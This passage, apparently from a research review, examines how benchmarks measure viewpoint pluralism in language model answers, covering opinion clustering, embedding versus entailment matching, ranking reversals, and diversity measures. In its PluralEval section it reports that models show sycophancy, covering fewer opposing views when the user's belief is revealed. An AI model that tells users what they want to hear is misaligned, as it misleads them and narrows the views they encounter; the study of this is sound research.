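Once the groups exist, researchers can use a language model to predict how each participant would have rated a new AI system's answers, which lets them score the system without recruiting more people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did this for three newer systems on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.348 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.327, both slightly below o4-mini's 0.362. Gemini 3 Pro scored lowest of all, at 0.188.

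This approach is particularly weak for one-person groups. Even the team's best prediction method, which used a participant's written answer and their ratings of other systems, was off by 0.66 points on average. A single error can decide whether a one-person group counts as covered, while in a group of 49 people, errors in opposite directions mostly cancel.

Fu and colleagues trained small models to present several perspectives and also used predicted ratings to test them on OvertonBench. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and gave it only the question, the participant's written answer and the new response. In Poole-Dayan's pilot, the same model's predictions differed from people's ratings by 0.94 points on average when it had only their written answers and no examples of their ratings.

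Fu and colleagues also changed the judge's instructions. The original prompt has the judge estimate how well the whole response represents the participant, which they argue favors a response that takes the participant's side over one that presents several views. In their version, a response earns a 4 if it contains a clear and sufficiently prominent perspective that matches the participant's view, whatever else it includes.

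The new wording is closer to the definition of Overton pluralism, which requires a response to contain each reasonable answer rather than endorse it. But it no longer measures what people in the original study reported. A supporter of gun rights who reads one fair sentence on the Second Amendment in a long answer might still feel poorly represented. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they changed what the test measures and call their version an adjusted setting. Their trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.428, and the best adjusted score in the human study was 0.417, but the two scores aren't comparable because they come from different judges answering different questions.

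### Groups of simulated politicians

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, also used the clustering method to study disagreement within Swiss political parties. He built AI agents to represent 138 members of the Swiss parliament, using their votes, speeches and other records from 2003 to 2023. For each of 12 proposals that later went to a popular vote, each party's agents commented on draft statements over five rounds, and a separate language model revised the drafts based on their comments. He then compared the revised statements with the party's own press release.

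To measure coverage, Gudiño-Rosero grouped the lawmakers into factions by their parliamentary votes, using the same k-means variant and the silhouette score. A statement covered a faction if the faction's agents gave it an average rating of at least 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each agent wrote one sentence on how far it agreed with the statement, and software converted that sentence into a rating by comparing it with five reference sentences, which ranged from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

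The AI-written statements covered significantly more factions than the press release on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats and 9 of 10 for The Centre. The advantage was less consistent for the right-wing Swiss People's Party (7 of 11) and the Evangelical People's Party (3 of 7). But the comparison favors the AI-written statements, because the agents that rated them had also suggested improvements to them, but not to the press releases. The press releases may also have been written to project unity rather than show internal disagreement.

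The groups also mean something different here, because OvertonBench participants voted on each other's opinions, while lawmakers vote on bills. Gudiño-Rosero notes that lawmakers' votes can reflect party discipline and the choice of agenda as well as personal views. Two lawmakers who disagree strongly in private could therefore end up in the same faction.

He also checked whether the agents rated press releases in line with what the lawmakers had said in speeches on the same proposals. The correlation between ratings based on the agents' records and ratings based on the speeches was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.25 for The Centre and 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. The Centre's nearly perfect result therefore comes from agents that may not represent its lawmakers well.

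Gudiño-Rosero reports that the difference in coverage between the AI-written statements and the press releases stayed stable when he varied the number of factions. OvertonBench still lacks a similar test. However, he compared two kinds of text within a party, and a ranking of eight systems with nearly equal scores would probably be more sensitive to how people are grouped.

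## Grouping free-text opinions by meaning

Poole-Dayan and colleagues could group people by their votes because they had recruited participants to read and judge each other's statements. Most opinions exist only as text, in forum threads, reviews and public comments, and nobody has voted on which of them express the same view. Software can group these opinions by meaning. It cuts the text into units, compares them, puts similar ones into groups that serve as the list of viewpoints, and then checks which groups an AI system's output matches. Each step has a setting that can determine whether two opinions count as one.

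### Cutting text into opinions

Here is an invented comment from a thread about gun laws: "As a teacher, I think every buyer should pass a background check. It would keep guns away from violent people, but hunters should be left alone." The comment contains one opinion if the unit is the whole comment, two if it is a sentence, and three if it is a single claim (a policy, a prediction and an exception). If the unit is a claim, the exception can form a group with other people's remarks about hunters, and a system that never mentions hunters would lose credit.

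*More Is Not More* sets unusually explicit rules for this step. A language model has to extract judgments, causal claims and recommendations that make sense without the surrounding text. It has to skip plain facts, practical advice, self-descriptions and empty hedges such as "It's complex". The teacher's job is a self-description, so it is left out of the data. The model might also leave out the view that gun policy is too complicated for a general rule. The instructions exclude only hedges "without substance", so it should keep a reasoned "it depends", but it has to tell the two apart. It may also split a text into too many opinions, since the models tested in *PERSPECTRA* tended to overcount them.

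Even the wording of the instructions affects how many claims a model extracts from a text. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of claims in language models' answers. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, then used Llama 3.1 70B to split the answers into about 70 million claims, three sentences at a time. Before that, they compared three versions of the instructions, using another language model as the judge. The shortest version asked only for a list of independent facts and missed an average of 0.06 relevant claims per passage. The longest gave detailed rules and examples and missed 0.25, or about one more claim in every five passages. The researchers chose the longest because its claims were slightly more faithful to the text, scoring 4.69 out of 5 compared with 4.58. A scorer more worried about losing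 minority views might well have chosen the shortest version.

### Comparing two opinions

The most common way to compare texts is with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can treat each list as an arrow in space and score the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The most important setting is the cutoff score above which two texts count as the same opinion.

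Embeddings handle contradictions badly. Wright and colleagues compared the sentence that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory with its denial and found a similarity of 0.94. When they compared it with the sentence that he is the father of quantum theory, the similarity was lower, at about 0.81. People on opposite sides of a political question also often use the same words, so embeddings may group their statements by subject rather than by side.

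Wright and colleagues therefore used entailment. Their software counts two claims as equivalent only if each implies the other, which a statement and its denial never do. The rule also settles whether a claim and a more specific version of it are one viewpoint or two, which the definition of Overton pluralism leaves open. "Require background checks and a waiting period" implies "require background checks", but the second doesn't imply the first, so they count as two. Embeddings might well treat them as one, depending on the cutoff. Mutual entailment is a strict test, and Wright and colleagues acknowledge that many real claims overlap only in part.

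It is also slow. Comparing millions of claims with each other would take too many tests, so for each claim the software uses embeddings to pick the six most similar earlier claims and tests only those. Fu and colleagues used a similar two-step method to remove redundant perspectives from their lists.

### Why similarity does not produce groups by itself

A partition needs a relation that carries over from one pair to the next. If A belongs with B, and B belongs with C, then A has to belong with C. Similarity doesn't work this way. Consider three positions:

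- A: ban military-style rifles
- B: ban all semi-automatic guns
- C: ban all privately owned guns

Suppose the similarity is 0.85 between A and B, 0.85 between B and C, and 0.6 between A and C. A cutoff of 0.9 gives three viewpoints, and a cutoff of 0.5 gives one. At a cutoff of 0.8, the grouping is ambiguous because A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. The scorer can link A and C through B and put all three in one group, even though a hunter who supports A may strongly oppose C. Or the scorer can require every pair in a group to match, and then B has to be grouped with either A or C, though it is equally similar to both. Depending on the grouping, a response that supports only A would cover all, half or a third of the viewpoints.

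Entailment avoids the problem in principle, because if A and B mean exactly the same thing, and so do B and C, then A and C do too. In practice, the software makes mistakes and overlooks small differences, and these can add up along a chain. The procedure that Wright and colleagues use doesn't rule this out, because it handles claims one at a time and a new claim needs to match only one member of a group to join it. Suppose the software accepts the pairs A–B and B–C but not A–C. If the claims arrive in the order A, B, C, then B joins A, and C joins through B, which makes one group. If they arrive in the order A, C, B, then A and C start separate groups and B joins whichever it matches better, which makes two groups. Finally, the software breaks up any group with more than 100 claims, which should cut some of the longest chains.

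Other clustering methods put the decision somewhere else, such as the number of groups in k-means. Density-based methods look for crowded regions of the space, so the researcher has to say how crowded a region must be, or how small a group may be. These methods also tend to leave isolated texts out of every group, and a rare opinion may then never reach the viewpoint list. (Some measures, such as the Vendi score, work directly from the similarities and don't form groups at all.)

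### Mixed groups and stray claims

Wright and colleagues compared their entailment method with DBSCAN, a density-based method, applied to embeddings of the same claims. A language model then read small samples of the results. It rated from 1 to 5 how far the claims in a group shared the same information, and judged whether claims left out of the groups should have been included.

| | Entailment | Embeddings with DBSCAN |
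|---|---|---|
| Cohesion of groups (out of 5) | 4.17 | 3.48 |
| Stray claims that belonged in a group | 13.8% | 0.4% |

Entailment gave purer groups but left more claims ungrouped. Embeddings left almost no claims ungrouped but put different claims together, probably in part because DBSCAN links claims in chains. With the settings used, a distance of 0.2 and a minimum of two claims per group, it groups any two claims connected by a series of steps of at most 0.2 each, however far apart the two claims are.

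The two kinds of error change the length of a viewpoint list in opposite directions. Suppose a discussion has three disputes with two sides each, and people make ten claims for each side. The correct list has six viewpoints. If one claim from each side is wrongly counted as its own viewpoint, the list grows to 12, and the effective number of viewpoints rises from 6 to 8.3. If the software instead merges the two sides of each dispute, the list shrinks to three. A response that supports only one side of each dispute should score 3/6. With the merged list, it scores 3/3, the maximum, despite being entirely one-sided. With the list of 12, it scores 6/12 if the matching software detects the three separated claims from those sides in the response, and 3/12 if it doesn't.

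Merging opposite sides seems the worse mistake for a pluralism score, because it hides the disagreement the score is supposed to measure. A scorer can remove stray claims by requiring at least two or three claims per group, though this also removes views that really are rare.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Wright and colleagues chose reasonable DBSCAN settings that gave a similar number of groups, but they didn't tune them, and they say tuning could improve DBSCAN's results. Cohesion is also hard to judge. The two human annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.44 before they discussed their disagreements. The language model's ratings correlated at 0.68 with the ratings the annotators agreed on afterward.

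The choice of method can change a study's conclusions. Using groups of equivalent claims, Wright and colleagues found that newer models mostly produce more varied claims than older ones, that small models produce more varied claims than large ones, and that giving a model search results increases variety. GPT-5 reached an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, below the 3,110 in the top web pages from a Google search. When they instead measured the average embedding similarity between whole responses, as some earlier studies had done, the effects of model size and search results disappeared, and so did most of the improvement over time. Embeddings may not be the only reason, because the second method also compares whole responses rather than individual claims.

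Stray claims can raise the effective number directly. They can also affect how much of each model's output Wright and colleagues keep, because the researchers trim the samples to equal completeness, which they estimate mainly from the share of claims that are alone in their group. A model whose claims are harder for the software to match would look both more varied and less completely sampled than it is.

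### Matching answers to Reddit discussions

PluralEval, the method that Mundada and colleagues introduce in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, uses the whole procedure to score language models. Its viewpoint lists come from about 1,200 Reddit threads in three communities. Two of the communities discuss economics and politics, and in the third, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Software breaks the comments into separate claims, groups them and summarizes each group. The tested model is prompted to list several opinions, for instance ten, that people might have on the question. Another language model then identifies which of the summaries the list expresses.

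The main finding is that models show sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When the prompt reveals what the user believes, the models cover fewer of the crowd's viewpoints, especially opposing ones. This result is probably less sensitive to the grouping than a ranking of models would be, because it compares each model with itself on the same list. The grouping could still affect the size of the drop, since leaving out the opposing side reduces coverage more if that side has many narrow entries.

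Knowing the user's belief also made models worse at judging which opinions are popular. In one check, GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two opinions from a thread about personal conflicts. It was right 77.4% of the time when it didn't know the user's view and 71.2% when it did. The correct answers also depend on the grouping, because each claim inherits the vote score of its comment and a group's popularity is the sum of its claims' scores. A group with 300 votes is more popular than one with 200, but if the software had split the larger group into two groups of 150, each would be less popular than the group with 200. If a comment yields two claims in the same group, its votes count twice.

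In the paper's public reviews, all three reviewers and the area chair thought it could be accepted. One reviewer praised the decision to break comments into small claims before grouping them, but asked whether one group might just restate another, giving "morally right" and "socially acceptable according to norms" as an example. Reasonable people could disagree about this example. In many threads the two phrases express the same verdict, but someone who thinks that breaking a social norm was right needs separate groups for them.

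Mundada and colleagues replied that human annotators had preferred their groups to another method's 65.5% of the time. This suggests that their lists have fewer duplicates than the alternative, but it doesn't show how many remain. The same reviewer pointed out that nobody had shown that higher scores correspond to what people perceive as greater pluralism. The researchers said this would be hard to test because annotators would have to know all of the crowd's viewpoints.

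Mundada and colleagues did test the matching step, after the same reviewer asked for evidence that it was reliable. On 100 pairs of an opinion and a model's output, the language model doing the matching agreed with human raters 80% of the time. In most disagreements, it was too lenient and accepted an opinion on the same topic that made a subtly different point. They argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models, because the same leniency applies to all of them.

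That is only partly convincing. The set was balanced between matches and non-matches, so if all 20 errors were lenient, the language model may have accepted up to 20 of 50 pairs that didn't match. If it wrongly credited 40% of the viewpoints each response missed, a response covering four of ten viewpoints would score 0.64 on average, and one covering two would score 0.52. The order would stay the same, but the gap would shrink from 0.20 to 0.12. The order could also change if some models benefited more than others from these errors, as a model that gives vague, general opinions probably would.

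The lists also reflect who writes on Reddit. Another reviewer noted that its users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform. Careful grouping cannot recover views that nobody posted, and Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that a benchmark can measure coverage only of viewpoints that its method of collecting opinions captures.

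### Matching by distance

A scorer can also compare a system's answers with each human answer directly, without grouping them. Zini Yang, Emily Wenger and Richard Jean So do this in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, which covers creative tasks instead of political opinions. They place a ball of fixed radius around each human answer in the embedding space and count that answer as covered if at least one of the model's answers falls inside the ball.

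Their illustration uses ideas for what to do with a rope. Four people suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. The model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. Its first idea matches two human ideas and its second matches one, so the model covers three of the four and scores 0.75. If a scorer treated the two lasso ideas as one, as most people would, the score would be 2/3. Without grouping, each near-duplicate counts separately, so the score favors common ideas much as weighted coverage does.

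The radius here serves the same purpose as the cutoff. Yang and colleagues based it on the typical distance between human answers and their neighbors, and tried a small, a medium and a large version. They then divided the models' average coverage by the coverage of a second, equally large sample of people at the same radius. On a task about uses for everyday objects, this ratio was 0.21 with the small radius, 0.40 with the medium one and 0.60 with the large one. On Harry Potter fan fiction, it rose from 0.36 to 0.70. The ratio stayed below 1 for all three radii on all three tasks, so the finding that these models cover less than people seems solid. How much less depends heavily on the radius, even though dividing by human coverage removes part of its effect.

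### A ranking that reverses

The clearest case of a changed ranking comes from book reviews. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Laura Majer, Jan Šnajder and Martin Tutek scored five language models at two levels of detail and got opposite rankings.

The researchers used 100 books from the review site Goodreads, with 1,500 human reviews of each. For each book, they formed the groups from 1,000 reviews and kept the other 500 for comparison. At the first level, software grouped sentences. It turned each one into an embedding, compressed it to five numbers and looked for dense regions with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that doesn't require the number of groups in advance. Each region is an "aspect" of the book that reviewers bring up, and sentences outside these regions are ignored. At the second level, the software grouped whole reviews. It counted how many of each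 review's sentences fell under each aspect, then used k-means to sort the reviews into five groups, which the researchers call perspectives.

The models reviewed the same books. The table shows coverage when they were prompted to write as different people, with the standard deviation across books.

| Model | Aspects covered (%) | Perspectives covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9 ± 2.6 | 33.8 ± 13.3 |
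| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2 ± 5.2 | 38.4 ± 17.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 75.6 ± 9.8 | 39.5 ± 17.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.1 ± 10.4 | 44.4 ± 19.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.5 ± 11.0 | 50.4 ± 19.8 |

The models are in reverse order in the second column. Gemini had the highest coverage of aspects, while GPT-4.1 mini had the highest coverage of perspectives. The distribution scores, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, also depended on the grouping. Gemini was closest to human reviewers in its mix of aspects and furthest from them in its mix of perspectives, though the differences in perspectives were very small.

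The first list divides sentences into 40 or so narrow viewpoints, and the second divides reviews into five broad ones. Neither is a finer version of the other, so the rules for merging don't determine how the two scores should relate. Gemini's reviews could together mention nearly every aspect and still be similar overall, for example if each covers plot, characters and style in similar proportions and adds one unusual remark. GPT-4.1 mini's reviews may mention fewer aspects but vary more in which ones they emphasize. Both results could be accurate descriptions of the same reviews.

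The differences in perspective scores are also small. With five groups per book, 33.8% is about 1.7 groups and 50.4% is about 2.5, so the first and last models differ by less than one group per book. The standard deviations show that scores vary widely from book to book. If the averages cover all 100 books, the gap between Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini is probably real, but the 1.1-point gap between Llama and OLMo 2 1B could easily be chance. All five models fall far short of the held-out human reviews, which covered 97.6% of the perspectives, and that difference is much more certain than the order of the models.

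The exact reversal appears only with the prompts that assign personas. When the models wrote reviews without personas, at either of two levels of randomness, OLMo 2 1B came first for both aspects and perspectives. Gemini was still second for aspects and last for perspectives, so the two rankings still conflict, though less neatly than the table suggests.

Review length could also explain some of the difference. Majer and colleagues define a perspective by the proportions of aspects in a review, but they describe the software as using counts. If the software didn't convert the counts into proportions, k-means would partly group reviews by length. People write both long and short reviews, while a language model given similar prompts probably writes reviews of similar length, so it would then miss some groups for reasons unrelated to its opinions. Rerunning the analysis with proportions, and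 with values of k other than five, would show how much of the reversal remains.

A different problem with the aspect groups is that they can combine praise and criticism. To check the groups, Majer and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 four sentences from one group and a fifth from another and asked it to find the intruder. It succeeded between 72.4% and 94.6% of the time, depending on how they chose the sentences, compared with 20% for guessing. So most groups have a recognizable theme. But in one failure, the theme was lists of books everyone should read, and the group contained both readers who urged others to read the book and a reader who couldn't see why it was on so many lists. GPT-4.1 picked the unimpressed reader's sentence as the intruder, although the clustering software had put it in the group.

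A model that wrote only enthusiastic sentences about such lists would get full credit for this aspect, and the models were more positive than people. On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment was 0.03 for the human reviews, 0.26 for Gemini with personas, and 0.66 for GPT-4.1 mini with personas. So even though Gemini covered 97.9% of aspects, it could have left out much of the criticism.

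## Disagreements that the list does not record

Majer and colleagues grouped sentences from book reviews, and a single group could mix praise with criticism. Praise versus criticism is therefore a hidden dimension of their list of groups, a kind of disagreement that the list does not record.

A list can omit a dimension of disagreement entirely, which is different from being coarse. A coarse list merges neighboring positions along a dimension it records. If a list on gun policy has only "stricter laws" and "looser laws", a scorer can make it finer by splitting "stricter laws" into weapon bans, background checks and waiting periods. But the list still won't show why people want these laws, however finely the scorer splits them.

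A list of stances can leave out other differences besides people's reasons. Two people may both choose "stricter laws" even though one votes on this issue alone and the other barely cares about it. They may also be thinking of different people, such as schoolchildren or victims of domestic violence, or raise different topics, such as gun shops or mental health care.

### Matching each dimension but not the combinations

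Suppose a city is considering a law requiring every shop to have a wheelchair ramp. Half of the residents support it because disabled people have a right to enter, and half oppose it because ramps cost too much. A model's answers are also split evenly, but the reason given for the law is that ramps pay for themselves by bringing in customers, and the reason given against it is that owners have a right to decide what to build.

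| Position | People (%) | Model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| For, on grounds of rights | 50 | 0 |
| For, on grounds of cost | 0 | 50 |
| Against, on grounds of rights | 0 | 50 |
| Against, on grounds of cost | 50 | 0 |

A scorer who records only stances, or only kinds of reason, finds an even split for both people and the model, so the total variation distance between them is 0. Across the four combinations of stance and reason, the distance is 1, the maximum, because the model never expresses a combination that anyone holds. Reporting the two separate scores side by side would not reveal this mismatch.

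Most cases are less extreme. If the model chose its stance and its reason independently, each combination would make up 25% of its answers and the distance would be 0.5. In general, if the model matches both even splits and gives "for, on grounds of rights" in a share $t$ of its answers, the distance is $1-2t$. Since $t$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5, a model with perfect scores on both dimensions can have any distance from 0 to 1.

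The same thing happens with real surveys. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares language models with simple statistical baselines. One baseline answers each question by drawing at random from the human answers to it, ignoring the simulated person's other answers. Of all the baselines, it best matches the distribution of human answers and worst matches the correlations between them.

Language models tend to make the opposite mistake, as Bang, Kim and Min (2026) show in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents and had the models answer questions from US surveys. The models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's answers. They then adjusted the models' answers to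 match a human sample's overall split on each question. In two tests on one survey, the correlations were still 1.54 and 2.43 times the human level. Scoring the adjusted answers one question at a time would have shown almost no error.

Making the answers more random lowers these correlations but also makes a simulated person less likely to give the same answer twice. With one model, the usual ways of adding variety cut this consistency to between 33% and 59% of what real respondents showed over ten days. Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person a few stable departures from the party line. At equal levels of consistency, this came closer to human correlations than any other method they tested, though the errors were still larger than those between two human samples. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) separately estimates how often each answer occurs and which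 answers occur together, which also narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

Recording combinations can change which method looks better. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer like members of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. One method described the group in the prompt. The other, OpinionGPT, gave the model extra training on Reddit posts from each group. On 193 World Values Survey questions, taken one at a time, OpinionGPT was closer to people's answers for eight of the ten groups.

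The researchers then combined the questions into 12 topics and checked whether attitudes that go together among people also go together in the models' answers. Here the prompts did better, correlating with the human pattern at 0.24, compared with −0.02 for OpinionGPT. Neither method did well, since two random halves of the human data correlated at 0.997. The reversal is less clear for individual questions, where the prompts were slightly better at matching which answers go together but slightly worse at matching how strongly. The researchers calculated these correlations from group averages, so the results show which attitudes go together across groups, not within one person.

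### Why nobody records every combination

If people can disagree on a question along $d$ yes-or-no dimensions, there are $2^d$ possible combinations of views. About 60 people answered each question in OvertonBench. If six dimensions divided them and opinion were spread evenly, about 25 of the 64 combinations would be empty. With ten dimensions, at least 964 of the 1,024 would be empty. Real opinions are not spread evenly, so even more would be empty, and the scorer couldn't tell whether nobody holds a combination or the sample missed the people who do.

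Sampling noise, which already inflates distances on long lists, then makes comparisons almost meaningless. If opinion were spread evenly over 1,024 combinations, the total variation distance between two random samples of 60 people would average about 0.94.

Analysts therefore usually describe opinions with one or two axes. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing AI answers on two or three, such as an economic, a social and a moral axis. A common way to find axes in data is principal component analysis (PCA), which treats each person's answers as a point in space and finds the direction in which the points are most spread out. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that has the most remaining spread, and so on. The analyst keeps the first few directions and discards the rest.

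Take two survey questions, one on background checks and one on banning certain weapons, with answers $x_1$ and $x_2$ rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If their correlation is $r$, and $r$ is positive, the first axis is their sum and the second is their difference:

$$z_1=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The first axis accounts for $(1+r)/2$ of the total variance. With a correlation of 0.6 that is 80%, so an analyst might well keep only this axis. But someone who strongly supports background checks and equally strongly opposes a ban scores 0 on it, the same as someone with no opinion on either. Dropping the other axis could therefore erase the mixed view in the gun-control example.

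PCA also ranks directions by how much people's answers vary, regardless of how much the differences matter to them. A yes-or-no question that divides people evenly has a variance of 0.25, while one on which 3% dissent has a variance of 0.029. Unless the analyst rescales the answers, the second question will hardly affect the axes, even if those 3% care about it more than anything else on the survey.

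The problem is worse if the analyst fits the axes to people's answers and then places a model's answers on them. In the wheelchair-ramp example, let "for" and "rights" be +1 and "against" and "cost" be −1. The residents are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a single axis captures all the variation among them. The model's answers are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which both project to 0 on that axis, so they all look moderate although none of them is.

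Even when two axes keep most of the variation, many other pairs may describe it equally well. Suppose one axis measures support for economic freedom and the other support for personal freedom. Turning both by 45 degrees gives one axis for freedom in general and another for whether someone values personal freedom more than economic freedom, which is close to the usual divide between left and right. This doesn't change the distances between people or the total variation that the two axes keep. PCA chooses the pair whose first axis has the most variation, but if opinion varies about equally in both directions, a slightly different sample can turn the axes.

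The choice of axes matters if a scorer cuts each axis at zero to get four viewpoints. On the original axes, someone at (1, 0.2) and someone at (0.2, 1) share a viewpoint, because both favor both kinds of freedom. On the turned axes they have different viewpoints, because one puts economic freedom first and the other puts personal freedom first. Social scientists haven't settled on one set of axes either. Williams and colleagues mention three well-known schemes for describing cultural values, by Inglehart and Welzel, Hofstede, and Schwartz, and each scheme divides those values differently.

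### Varied in one respect, uniform in another

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement on verdicts separately from agreement on reasons. Human annotators and language models judged 500 short moral scenarios. For some scenarios, they also chose which of ten moral principles applied, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing respect. The table shows the average agreement between two people, between two leading models, and between a person and a model. For principles, agreement is the number both chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. The last column also includes smaller open models.

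| | Two people | Two leading models | Person and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 0.88 | 0.91 | not reported |
| Principles, everyday wrongdoing | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The leading models matched the annotators' majority verdict 88–89% of the time. Their reasons matched people's much less often, but people's reasons also differed a lot from each other's, so the models are not the main cause of the low numbers in the last column. The models disagree with each other on verdicts almost as much as people do, but the principles in their reasons are far more uniform than people's.

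In one scenario, someone is asked whether they aren't supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but their reasons differed. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. The study is small, with three annotators per scenario from a pool of five with similar Central European backgrounds, and the researchers deliberately chose scenarios that depend on moral considerations.

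*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found a similar narrowness. It compared language models' judgments of 1,618 personal dilemmas from Reddit with about 32 human verdicts and explanations for each. The researchers sorted the values in the explanations into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up only 35.2%. Nine values appeared in both top tens, so a short list of popular values would have missed most of the difference. The 60 categories also started from an automatic clustering that five annotators then revised, and the original clusters were poorly separated, with a silhouette score of 0.09. Recording reasons therefore requires another list, with the same problems of splitting and merging.

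Systems can also take the same side but raise different topics. For *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 language models to say in one sentence how best to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings and repeating each 50 times. They extracted key terms from the 92,800 answers and sorted them into 48 topics, partly by hand. A list with only "for climate action" and "against climate action" would have shown almost no variation, because the prompts presuppose that action is needed.

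The extra training that turns a base model into an assistant changed the topics considerably. After it, models proposed renewable energy much more often and alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches much less. The researchers say renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely, but their statistic measures odds, not probability. If a base model mentioned the topic in 10% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to 83%, which is about eight times as many answers.

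Peter and colleagues then asked four commercial models to brainstorm 15 ideas and make them bolder before answering. This increased the overall variety of the answers, measured by the average distance between key terms, but alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches still hardly appeared, and clean transportation became rarer. A single diversity score would have shown only the improvement. The study is limited because it compares trained models with base models rather than with people, and because a model that names one solution in a one-sentence answer might list several in a longer one. A smaller test on poverty and homelessness found the same pattern, with the trained models proposing a universal basic income more often and reforms aimed at landlords less often.

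In creative tasks, the models in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* looked very human by one measure and not by another. Between 94% and 98% of their answers were close to at least one human answer, slightly more than the 90–93% for a second sample of people. But the models came close to only 35% of the human answers on uses for a rope, 39% on a task that asks for ten unrelated words, and 47% on Harry Potter fan fiction. The second sample of people reached about 89% on all three. The models fell furthest behind on unusual answers. Making their output more random helped, raising coverage of the rope answers from 21% to 50%, but also produced more answers unlike any human one. (All five models are fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters.)

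Yang and colleagues also found that 915 of 2,000 human-written fan fiction passages had no close match among one model's stories. Passages with a match were 30 percentage points more likely to include a character from the original books and 20 points more likely to include a familiar setting. Those without a match more often had sentence fragments and characters from outside the series. Some of this may be because the model wrote complete short stories, while many of the human texts were excerpts.

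A passage that counts as covered can still differ from its match in ways the score doesn't measure. Two people and two language models checked pairs of neighboring texts. They judged 52% of the covered passages clearly similar to the model's text in theme, 43% in style and 32% in events. For neighboring texts by two different people, the figures were 62%, 70% and 42%. The models fall furthest short in style, so a score that counts these passages as covered makes their writing look more varied than it is.

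### Which omissions matter

Every list omits some differences, so a critic has to show that a particular omission matters. A list that recorded every difference would put each person in a separate viewpoint, and each extra dimension leaves fewer people in each combination. (Satosi Watanabe proved a related theorem, covered in a later section, that any two things are equally similar unless some properties count for more than others.)

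A reasonable test is that a dimension matters if recording it changes the ranking of systems, or if leaving it out hides a group that regards itself as distinct. The choice between "gun" and "firearm" would probably meet neither condition. The reasons behind moral verdicts seem to meet the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human majority's verdicts 88.9% and 88.7% of the time, but Gemini's mix of reasons was substantially further from people's than Claude's was.

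News coverage gives a similar result. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026) uses French headlines from 2022 to 2025 to rank news outlets by how unusual their choice of stories is and by how unusual their use of charged language is, and the two rankings differ. The weekly JDD stands out for its choice of stories but not for its wording, and the reverse is true of the broadcaster TF1 Info.

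A change in ranking is good evidence only if it is larger than chance would produce. When systems are nearly tied, almost any new dimension will reorder some of them, so the scorer should check whether the new order holds up in repeated samples. Whether the ranking changes also depends on which systems are compared. If they all neglect the same topic, recording it may lower every score without changing the order, as roughly happened with alternative economic systems in the climate study.

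That is why the test also covers whether groups would object to being merged. People who think that stopping climate change requires a different economic system would probably object to sharing a viewpoint with people who only want more solar panels. A scorer could check by showing each group a response that contains only the other group's view and asking whether it represents their own. If most say no, the list should record the difference, even if every system gets the same score.

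## Scores that depend less on a single list

Pluralism is hard to score without a list of viewpoints, but a scorer can make the result less sensitive to the list. Some measures count two nearly identical views as little more than one. Others protect any large enough group of people who agree, compare a system's answers with those of individual people, or repeat the calculation on many lists. With each of these methods, the scorer still has to make at least one choice that can change the result.

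### Counting similar views as little more than one

The effective number of viewpoints rises when a scorer splits a category, even if the two halves are nearly the same. Ecologists have this problem with species, because a forest with ten kinds of pine is less varied than one with ten unrelated kinds of tree. In 2012 Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a family of diversity measures that take similarity into account. The simplest to calculate is the measure of order 2:

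$$D_2=\frac{1}{\sum_i\sum_j p_i\,Z_{ij}\,p_j}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of people who hold view $i$, and $Z_{ij}$ is the similarity between views $i$ and $j$, from 0 for unrelated views to 1 for identical ones. The sum is the average similarity between the views of two people picked at random. (The order sets how much common views count compared with rare ones. Lower orders give rare views more influence.)

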